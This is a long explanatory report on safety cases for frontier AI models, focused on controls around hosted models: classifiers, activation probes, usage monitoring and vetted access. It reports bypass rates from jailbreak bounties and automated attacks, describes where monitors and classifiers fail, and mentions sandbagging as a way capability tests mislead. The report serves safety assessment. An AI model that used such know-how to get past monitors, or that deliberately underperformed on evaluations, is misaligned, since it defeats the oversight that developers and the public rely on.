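# Safety cases for AI systems that rely on monitoring and access controls around the model

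## What a safety case is and what surrounds a deployed model

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since the 1960s, and the aviation, railway and driverless car industries adopted them later. Companies that develop large AI models began using them around 2024, when they could mostly argue that their models were too weak to cause serious harm. Some models are now strong enough to cause such harm, and their developers argue that safeguards (measures meant to prevent harm from a model) stop people from misusing the models. Many of these safeguards sit outside the model, including detectors that block dangerous requests, rules on who gets access, and staff who review suspicious activity. The strength of such an argument therefore depends partly on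 software, people and contracts that a test of the model doesn't cover.

### Objective, argument, evidence, scope

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. Their example is a probability below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths, though they expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as a claim that the model stays below some capability threshold. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is anything that supports those claims, such as test results, expert judgement or records of procedures. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds, including the system's design, its safeguards, and whether outsiders can download the model or only send it requests. It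 also lists the changes that would require a new case.

On this account, the system counts as unsafe until the developer persuades a reviewer otherwise, so gaps in the evidence count against the developer. The argument must also be about outcomes, so even a developer that ran every recommended test has to explain why the results mean that the risk is low. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides whether the system goes ahead.

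Safety cases are a legal duty in British nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses each site, and the standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the operator must also identify the conditions and limits that safety requires, so the scope of the argument becomes a set of rules for running the plant. A separate ONR guide explains what inspectors should expect on who owns a safety case and how the owner keeps it up to date.

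Aerospace engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on its whole development process. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test such as a simulated bird strike is one step among many. They think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of this practice.

Driverless cars are a recent addition. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation relies on a safety case from the manufacturer. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must also run safety management systems that auditors check. A related UN proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds virtual, track and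 road tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note from the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single pass mark for performance.

A car's only task is to drive, but people use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario one by one. One way to make the assessment manageable is to consider one kind of harm at a time.

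### A claim tree for a hosted chatbot

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, in which smaller claims support a top claim and evidence supports the smallest claims. The tree below is an example for a hosted chatbot, one whose model stays on machines the provider controls. The provider is the company that hosts the model and runs the controls around it, and is usually also the developer.

- Top claim: the chatbot, as the provider runs it, does not materially help anyone make a biological weapon.
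  - Model branch: the model itself gives no such help.
    - It lacks the capability. Evidence: capability tests with the safeguards off.
    - Or it has the capability and reliably refuses. Evidence: tests in which skilled people try to talk it round.
  - Controls branch: measures around the model keep such help from reaching an attacker.
    - Classifiers (separate detectors that read requests and answers) catch dangerous exchanges on every route to the model. Evidence: attempts to defeat the classifiers, and records of which traffic passes through them.
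    - The weaker model that takes over flagged requests lacks the capability. Evidence: capability tests of the weaker model.
    - Users with fewer restrictions have a genuine identity and purpose. Evidence: vetting records.
    - Staff find and cut off anyone who slips past the classifiers before that person has learned much. Evidence: response times in drills and real incidents.
    - Nobody outside can copy the model. Evidence: security reviews.

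Either branch could support the top claim alone if it were strong enough. Within the controls branch, the claims mostly depend on one another. An excellent classifier achieves little if an attacker can steal the model and run it elsewhere, or can pass the vetting under a false name. A provider can tolerate a classifier that misses a few requests if its staff respond quickly to what monitoring finds, unless one missed answer is enough to do the damage. A reviewer would also want "materially" defined. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "uplift" for help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. That definition gives the top claim a baseline.

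In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic stated that, according to its capability assessments, its model Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon. A safety case for this model therefore can't claim that it is unable to give such help, and has to rely on the controls around it. The model is still trained to refuse, but Anthropic names classifiers as one of its core protections.

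When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, the system hands the request to another model, called a fallback, and the question of inability arises again for that model. At the launch in June, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August, the biology fallback was the newer Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to a malicious user. That description only compares the two models, whereas the tree needs evidence that Opus 5 is too weak to help materially or that its own safeguards make up the difference. Tests of Opus 4.8 cannot establish either claim about Opus 5.

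### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a tutoring app how a certain toxin works. The student is the user. The company behind the app is the deployer, an organisation that builds a product or service on a provider's model. The question can meet a control at each of these points:

1. The student signs in. The deployer decides who may hold an account and can suspend one.
2. The app adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions to the model, and may run a filter of its own. The deployer is in charge of both.
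3. The request reaches the provider, directly or through a cloud platform. The provider checks which account sent it and what that account may do. Vetted accounts meet fewer restrictions.
4. The provider's classifier reads the request. If it flags the question, the system blocks it or passes it to the fallback model.
5. The model answers, or declines because of its training. The developer, here also the provider, did that training before release.
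6. The provider's classifier reads the answer and can stop it.
7. The answer returns to the app, where the deployer can filter it again. If the app lets the model take actions, such as sending email, the deployer can also require a person's approval first.
8. Afterwards, software or staff look through stored exchanges for patterns that no single request reveals. Usually the provider does this.

The deployer may know who the student is but doesn't control the provider's classifiers. The provider may see only the deployer's account, which hundreds of students use. A claim such as "we cut off repeat offenders" can therefore require both companies to act.

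Controls can also differ between products that use the same model. Anthropic addressed some child-safety weaknesses in the model behind Fable 5 largely by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service, and left training changes for later releases. A deployer that uses the model through the API writes its own system prompt, so the tutoring app would not get that fix.

Responsibility for a control can also move from the provider to the customer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days so that it could look for new attacks, including attacks spread across many requests. In September 2026, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for business customers in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Under this system, customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default carry out any human review themselves. Until the system reached them, eligible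 customers could use the model with no data retention. For these customers, the last step of the path moves to the customer or, in the interim, lacks the stored exchanges it depends on. The evidence for the monitoring claim has to change too, because the provider's response times show little about how quickly a customer's staff would act.

An auditor outside this path checks whether the smaller claims imply the top one and whether the evidence supports them, for instance by repeating some of the tests. Some of these checks are more independent than others. The 2026 review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results.

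### What a test of the model leaves out

Capability, trained refusals and alignment (how far the model pursues what its developers and users intend) are properties of the model. They are in its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights copies them too. Classifiers, permissions, monitoring and weight security are controls around the model. Users interact with the deployed system, which combines the model and these controls.

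Anthropic's current top models illustrate the difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic reported different scores for the previous pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, with 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. It tested Fable with its production safeguards on, so weaker models completed some of the tasks, which the company thinks probably lowered Fable's score.

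Controls can also change while the model stays the same. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked a recently reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. Less than six weeks later, it loosened the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The model had not changed, but a safety test from mid-June would not cover either of the new classifier settings.

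Each kind of claim therefore needs its own kind of test. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards to measure what Mythos 5.1 could do in a cyberattack. To test whether the safeguards on Fable 5.1 would hold, it attacked them and paid outside organisations to do the same. Even a test with the safeguards on may not show whether they can be evaded. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, but those runs did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, which the company tested separately. A result is useful to a reviewer only if it comes with the model version, the state of the safeguards and the effort that went into defeating them.

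*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that many controls for the most capable models have not been in use for long, which makes their effectiveness hard to judge in advance. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring after release. If a case assumes that a safeguard works at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate, and should revise the case if someone finds a new way around the safeguard.

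All of this applies only to hosted models. When a developer publishes the weights for download, whoever runs the model decides which controls to put around it, and the provider's account checks, classifiers and monitoring no longer apply unless that person rebuilds them. The model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them. A safety case for publishing weights must therefore rest mainly on what the model cannot do, even after such tampering. If the case turns out to be wrong, the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model can do the same things with them as someone who downloads published weights, so every other claim in the controls branch depends on the security of the weights.

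## 2023 to August 2025: from what models cannot do to what safeguards prevent

Until spring 2025, AI companies mostly argued that a model was safe because it lacked the capability to cause the harm in question, even for models they hosted themselves. Researchers call this an inability argument. The companies had also published rules for when that argument failed. It failed for four of them between May and August 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their strongest models would help someone make a biological weapon.

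### Rules for capabilities that had not arrived

Karnofsky (2024) calls these rules if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the release. The first set came in September 2023 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to offer much beyond what a search engine could. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy and sustain itself without human help.

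Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of a given ability would have needed without later improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger at about a sixth of the level that worried the company, and staff would repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the trigger in one round could then reach at most two-thirds of the worrying level by the next, which left some room for training to continue during testing. This assumes that the tests find what the model can do, and Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody could put a true upper bound on a generative model's capabilities.

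If a test triggered, Anthropic would pause training until it had secured the weights well enough. It would release the model only if leading experts spent dozens of hours per topic attacking it, with its refusals and misuse detection switched on, and failed to get help with a catastrophe. The capability tests ignored refusals because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. The level 3 rules also required automated misuse detection and storing exchanges for 30 days, and they allowed special access for vetted researchers. Anthropic had sketched a safeguard argument (a capable model is safe because safeguards stop people from misusing it) about twenty months before it had to make one.

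OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, once without protections and once with them. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with the protections on. A model counted as high on weapons if, for example, it enabled someone with one introductory biology course to create a biological threat. OpenAI could still release such a model if protections, such as limiting access to trusted users, brought the score down to medium. OpenAI (2025) still listed the medium limit in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

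Sixteen companies promised similar policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine set capability thresholds. A policy without a threshold does not clearly state when its commitments apply.

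For a year and a half, the companies mostly tested whether their models had dangerous capabilities and seldom needed the safeguards they had promised for models that did. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, still assessed even the most powerful models as unable to pose catastrophic risks. Developers rarely explained why their test results supported that conclusion. Buhl and colleagues found the inability argument implicit in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models.

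### An inability argument written out

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, made the argument explicit for cyberattacks. Four of the seven authors worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the AI Security Institute. Their top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. For attacks of a familiar kind, the support for that claim comes in four steps:

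1. Choose threat models. Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.
2. Find proxy tasks. Nobody can let a model loose on a real power grid, so testers use exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They also need to know how non-experts and apprentices score without the model, or the model's own score means little.
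3. Test as hard as the threat demands. For a skilled attacker, that means giving the model tools, writing software that lets it work through many steps, and training it further on worked solutions. Testers stop when more effort brings little improvement.
4. Leave a margin. The developer sets the thresholds conservatively, so that later improvements in how people use the model don't carry it into dangerous territory. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest testing easier versions of each task as well, to see how far away the danger is.

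A model that scores below the apprentice on every exercise cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice, provided that the exercises predict real ability and the testers elicited the model's best performance. The developer repeats this reasoning for the other threat models and argues that the list is complete.

This scheme doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, because nobody can write a proxy task for an attack nobody has imagined. For those, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They note that this could fail because the harm could happen faster than the response, and because a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Even the model inability argument of 2024 therefore depended in part on controls run by the provider.

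### Why the argument fails

A model may fail at a task that it is capable of doing. The testers may have done too little to draw the ability out, which researchers call weak elicitation. Attackers may also have better material than the testers, such as a state's private database of software vulnerabilities. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task, but this can still miss an ability, for instance if the model would have solved the task in a different way. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, though in 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of this.

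The choice of tasks is another weak point. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model fails, so Goemans and colleagues want outsiders to check the selection. Governments also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may never think to test for them.

Even a sound test result can become outdated, because better prompts and tools make a model more useful to attackers without any change to its weights. By 2025, OpenAI treated a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

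The main problem for inability arguments in 2025 was that models began to pass the tests. An inability argument needs the model to fail, so a developer whose model passes can no longer use the test to show that it is safe. Nor does passing prove that the model is dangerous, since answering hard questions about virology is not the same as growing a virus. Early that year, according to METR, OpenAI judged that its deep research system, without protections, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By August, leading models outscored almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialities, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post on a blog that rates AI companies' safety practices.

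Gaps in the evidence count against the developer, so the developer needs another argument if a test is inconclusive, just as it would if the result were alarming.

### Where safeguards stood among the alternatives

Clymer and colleagues had set out the alternatives in March 2024. They sorted safety arguments into four categories and explained them using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

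| Family | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't cause a catastrophe, even with no restrictions | The robber is an infant |
| Control | It can't cause one, given the measures around it | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | The robber doesn't steal |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond |

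Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. They rated inability arguments as strong and practical but poor at scaling. A system able to do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capability, so the argument would stop working as systems became most useful.

A hosted chatbot's safeguards fall into two of the families. Classifiers belong to control, while trained refusals that withstand attempts to persuade the model belong to trustworthiness. The two also depend on each other, because a control argument in which one model monitors another requires evidence that the monitor is reliable. Both kinds of argument assume that nobody can steal the weights.

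The central claim of a control argument is that users can't get round the controls. The developer supports it by having a red team (people paid to defeat the safeguards) try its best and fail. As with inability testing, failure can mean that the testers weren't good enough. Clymer and colleagues think the red team has some advantages over real attackers, since it knows how the safeguards work and can try more attacks.

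Buhl and colleagues adopted the four families in October 2024 and added that a developer could also compare its system with others or appeal to guidelines. They expected the first safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to move away from it. They worried that methods for supporting the other arguments were immature and that the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them. UK AISI's undated overview, *Safety cases at AISI*, similarly said that nobody could yet build a full safety case that would scale to much more advanced models, with risks such as loss of control. Preventing misuse of a chatbot was a narrower problem, but a worked example of a safety case for it appeared only in May 2025, the month Anthropic first needed such a case.

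### OpenAI's Safeguards Reports

OpenAI updated its rules on April 15, 2025, shortly before it had to apply them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the company had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of the models' own limitations. Its tests had shown that even the most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology. It expected that to change soon. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said that safety would "increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards in place".

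The new framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

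For such a release, staff have to write a Capabilities Report, which covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each one with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. In 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same tests with and without protections and compare the scores. The Safeguards Report is closer to a safety case because it describes how an attacker would proceed and what would stop each attempt.

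OpenAI gives three examples of claims about malicious users. The first is that they can't get the model to help, because it refuses and its refusals withstand attack. The second is that staff and software catch those who do get help before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is that the people with access are not the kind who would cause the harm. These claims need quite different evidence. A red team can test refusals in a few weeks, but a claim about catching users depends on how fast staff respond over time.

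An internal group of safety leaders reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework sets no number for "sufficiently minimize", so the same people judge how much risk is acceptable and whether the safeguards keep risk to that level. OpenAI may bring in outside testers and experts, but it doesn't promise to do so for every release.

### Four companies, May to August 2025

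Anthropic was the first of the four to make the change, with Claude Opus 4 in May. Under the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on May 14, a model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons. According to Stein-Perlman's summary, all four companies said that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Each company therefore had to show that extremists could neither misuse the hosted model nor steal its weights.

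For Opus 4, Anthropic cited classifiers that block dangerous answers, and published an outline of its plan with evidence that the classifiers were hard to defeat. Stein-Perlman found the evidence decent and Anthropic's publications better than the others', but thought they fell short of a full safety case. On theft, Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. Its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. Stein-Perlman objected that the exclusion probably covered many employees, and that an outsider who hacks one of them gains the same access.

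OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and in August with GPT-5. It described the risk as biological and chemical, but made clear elsewhere that it mainly meant biological. It too relied on classifiers and published a reasonable plan with decent evidence. It said it had sufficiently minimised security risks, but gave no details and did not say which kinds of attackers it could keep out.

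In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used classifiers, but its report contained almost no information about its safeguards, not even whether the classifiers blocked harmful answers. The company claimed to meet the second of five security levels for model weights. Stein-Perlman believed the claim but thought the level too low, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them.

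xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model had dangerous biological and chemical capabilities and needed safeguards. It reported having "filters" against weapons-related abuse, without explaining what they were or how well they worked. It also reported that the model, even without filters, answered none of a set of harmful requests by default and 1% when someone used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). Stein-Perlman doubted this, since Grok answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin, though he allowed that xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. He found the company's claim to be secure against non-state thieves very implausible.

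Of these four announcements, those from Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders some evidence to criticise, but readers of the Google DeepMind and xAI documents mostly had to take the safeguards on trust.

### Adequate if enabled

Stein-Perlman judged overall that some companies' safeguards against misuse seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always enabled. That uncertainty is about coverage, the share of a model's activity to which a safeguard applies. A red team's failure to beat a classifier is no evidence about traffic that never passes through it. Even high average coverage gives little assurance, because an attacker will look for the route that the classifier misses.

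Exceptions were a realistic worry. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had said it would consider switching off its misuse detection for a very limited number of low-risk uses. That provision applied to level 2 models, but it shows that a provider can run the same model with and without a safeguard. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post reported that Claude Opus had cut off an answer about a fictional galactic empire in mid-sentence, and guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had set off the biology filter. If the guess is right, the filter was running in that chat, but the incident does not show whether it was running in other products.

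Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies had relied on the inability argument for too long. They had claimed that earlier models such as Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, and in his view their test reports didn't support this. OpenAI maintained in April that its tests did support it. Stein-Perlman was an outsider reading published documents, so he could not show that the models were dangerous. But the burden of proof lay with the companies, and if their reports were inconclusive, they had released those models without the robust safeguards that a model with those capabilities would need.

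He still considered misuse of hosted models a relatively small problem compared with stolen weights and models that pursue their own goals. One reason was that a safeguard only has to keep a model from adding to what people can get from open-weight, poorly guarded or stolen models. Anthropic had rejected this approach in 2023, excluding other companies' language models from its baseline so that no company could use another's dangerous release to justify its own.

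By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all reserved the right to do less if their competitors did less. OpenAI would do so only if it announced the change, stayed more protective than the competitor, and judged that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise. Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors.

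## 2025: how classifiers, usage monitoring and vetted access work

Providers that can't argue that their models are too weak to do harm rely mainly on three controls. They use classifiers to keep dangerous answers from users, usage monitoring (the review of activity during or after use) to cut off people who get such answers anyway, and vetted access to relax restrictions only for legitimate users.

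Classifiers, usage monitoring and vetted access do not make the model itself less capable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that safety engineers prefer designing a hazard out of a product to guarding against it, because even a well-designed guard can fail. All three controls are guards, so a safety case that relies on them needs evidence of how often they fail.

### Classifiers on requests, answers and internal activity

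The simplest classifier is a general-purpose language model instructed to label texts as harmful or not. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in its report on safeguards that this is easy to set up, but costs and delays grow with the number of texts the model processes. A developer can train a smaller model instead. Anthropic generates the training examples for its classifiers from written rules on what is and isn't allowed, which it calls a constitution.

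A third type, the probe, reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The Forum warns that developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model. Test results for a probe therefore can't simply carry over to the next version's safety case.

Some answers look harmless when a classifier checks them without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded by having one classifier check both together. To save money, Anthropic put a probe in front of it that scores every exchange and passes only those above a threshold to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are tolerable at this stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

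The developer chooses the threshold at which the classifier blocks an exchange. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones. A reviewer therefore needs to know what share of each the classifier blocks at the same threshold, and needs a description of the test material.

The newest results, from November 2026, show how much a classifier's performance depends on the test material. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that they used as a text classifier. The probe wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in this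 test, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another dataset. On single requests, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. A language model labelled the passages in the main test, and the researchers left out those it couldn't label with confidence, so the 93.1% figure applies to relatively clear cases.

They also replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 0.56% that succeeded and went undetected when the probe was added. This is a large drop, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt. For 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still got past the probe.

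Cunningham and colleagues let people attack the classifiers directly. Testers in a bounty programme looked for a single technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The researchers tested four designs:

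| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

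The last design went through about 1,700 hours of attacks. The three newer designs did better per attempt than the oldest, but they had only eight high-risk vulnerabilities between them, too few to tell which of the three is strongest. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the attackers' skill. Experts outside the bounty programme defeated the third design with techniques that worked across many questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

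Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and designed new types that did better. They also had a language model decide the roughly 8% of cases in which the probe was unsure. This combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

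An older Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), shows why developers added classifiers to trained refusals. In a sample of testers' prompts, 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against a model with it. Adding a classifier on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding a second one on answers reduced it to 0.5%. Together, the classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that got past the model's safety training. The 0.5% figure makes them look more effective than that because most of the prompts failed even against the model without safety training.

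### Usage monitoring and false alarms

A classifier assesses one exchange as it happens, while usage monitoring can cover an account's whole history and leads to a decision about the user. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes detection systems that monitor all products using the company's most advanced models. If an answer looks unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, and human reviewers join when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a provider may also end the session or, in severe cases, inform the police. The Forum adds that users may not want a company to store their conversations for later review.

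A provider that claims to cut off attackers in time should measure how many test attackers it detects, how long each keeps access after the first harmful exchange, and how much each learns in that time. It also needs evidence that a banned user can't open another account.

People may judge ambiguous cases better than software, but the Forum calls human review inherently slow and difficult to scale. The size of the problem depends on how rare attackers are. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million sessions in a month, and 10 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

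- Malicious sessions flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless sessions flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Only about one flag in 5,300 marks a malicious session, even though the classifier is right about 99.5% of all sessions. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the month's flags would take more than 4,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 26 people. Reviewers who see so few malicious sessions might well come to expect harmless ones and clear malicious ones by mistake. Automatically suspending every flagged account would punish thousands of innocent users for each attacker. A single flag can justify blocking one answer, which is only a minor inconvenience to a harmless user, but a suspension needs more evidence.

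A better catch rate would hardly help the reviewers. Catching every malicious session would add only half a session to their queue on average, while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would remove 45,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's newest design refused 0.05% of live queries, but a session can contain many queries, so its rate per session could be higher.

The provider could also add a second automatic check. Suppose it forwards to staff 90% of the malicious sessions it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would see about 500 harmless sessions and eight or nine malicious ones, which a small team could manage, but the system would miss one more attacker. The reduction in workload also depends on the second check not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both flag biology homework as weapons research, staff still have to review it.

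In practice, the provider doesn't know there were 10 malicious sessions, because it can't count the ones it missed. It estimates its catch rate from test attacks, and real attackers may behave differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that the signals behind monitoring can degrade as users and models change, so a catch rate measured at launch may not last.

### Vetted access

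Better classifiers can't solve every case, because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus. Wherever a provider draws the line, a system that relies only on the text will refuse some researchers and help some attackers. Users can explain why they are asking, but the system can't check the explanation.

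Wybitul proposes to match verified credentials to categories of output:

1. The provider defines categories of risky output, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
2. An outside organisation that already verifies identities checks the user's credentials, ideally before the user needs them.
3. A classifier assigns the model's output to a category.
4. The system lets the answer through only if the user has the credentials for that category.

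The proposal starts with two categories of content. Standard content, such as everyday questions and general programming, needs no verification. High-risk content includes advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. Access to it requires an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation of the affiliation by an authorised representative. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

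If the classifier is confident that an answer belongs to the high-risk category and the user isn't verified, the system refuses and explains which credentials are missing. In borderline cases, the model continues and the provider logs the exchange for later review. Verified users get their answers without interruption, but their exchanges are also logged. The classifier's task probably becomes easier, since it has to recognise a topic rather than an intention. But borderline cases go into a review queue like the one in the example above, so the number of false alarms still matters.

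Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model. A training method called gradient routing would concentrate specialist knowledge in a small module, and the system would check the user's credentials whenever that module became active. A separate classifier is usually weaker than the model it watches and can miss things the model can recognize. The built-in design would avoid this weakness, but it is a theoretical proposal that still needs tests on large models. Wybitul does not settle which credentials to accept and concedes that the scheme raises privacy concerns and could give some people less access than others.

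Providers have introduced simpler versions, in which approved users get a less restricted model or service. Anthropic does this with Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, with access for defensive work to follow through the Daybreak Blue programme.

Vetting can show who somebody is and where they work, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do and no evidence of who else might use the account. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that providers require good security practices from vetted users and watch for warning signs such as logins from unexpected places. It also accepts that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when the work is sensitive or classified. A provider could then have the least monitoring of the users with access to the most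 dangerous capabilities, and its safety case would depend heavily on the vetting.

### Layers that fail together

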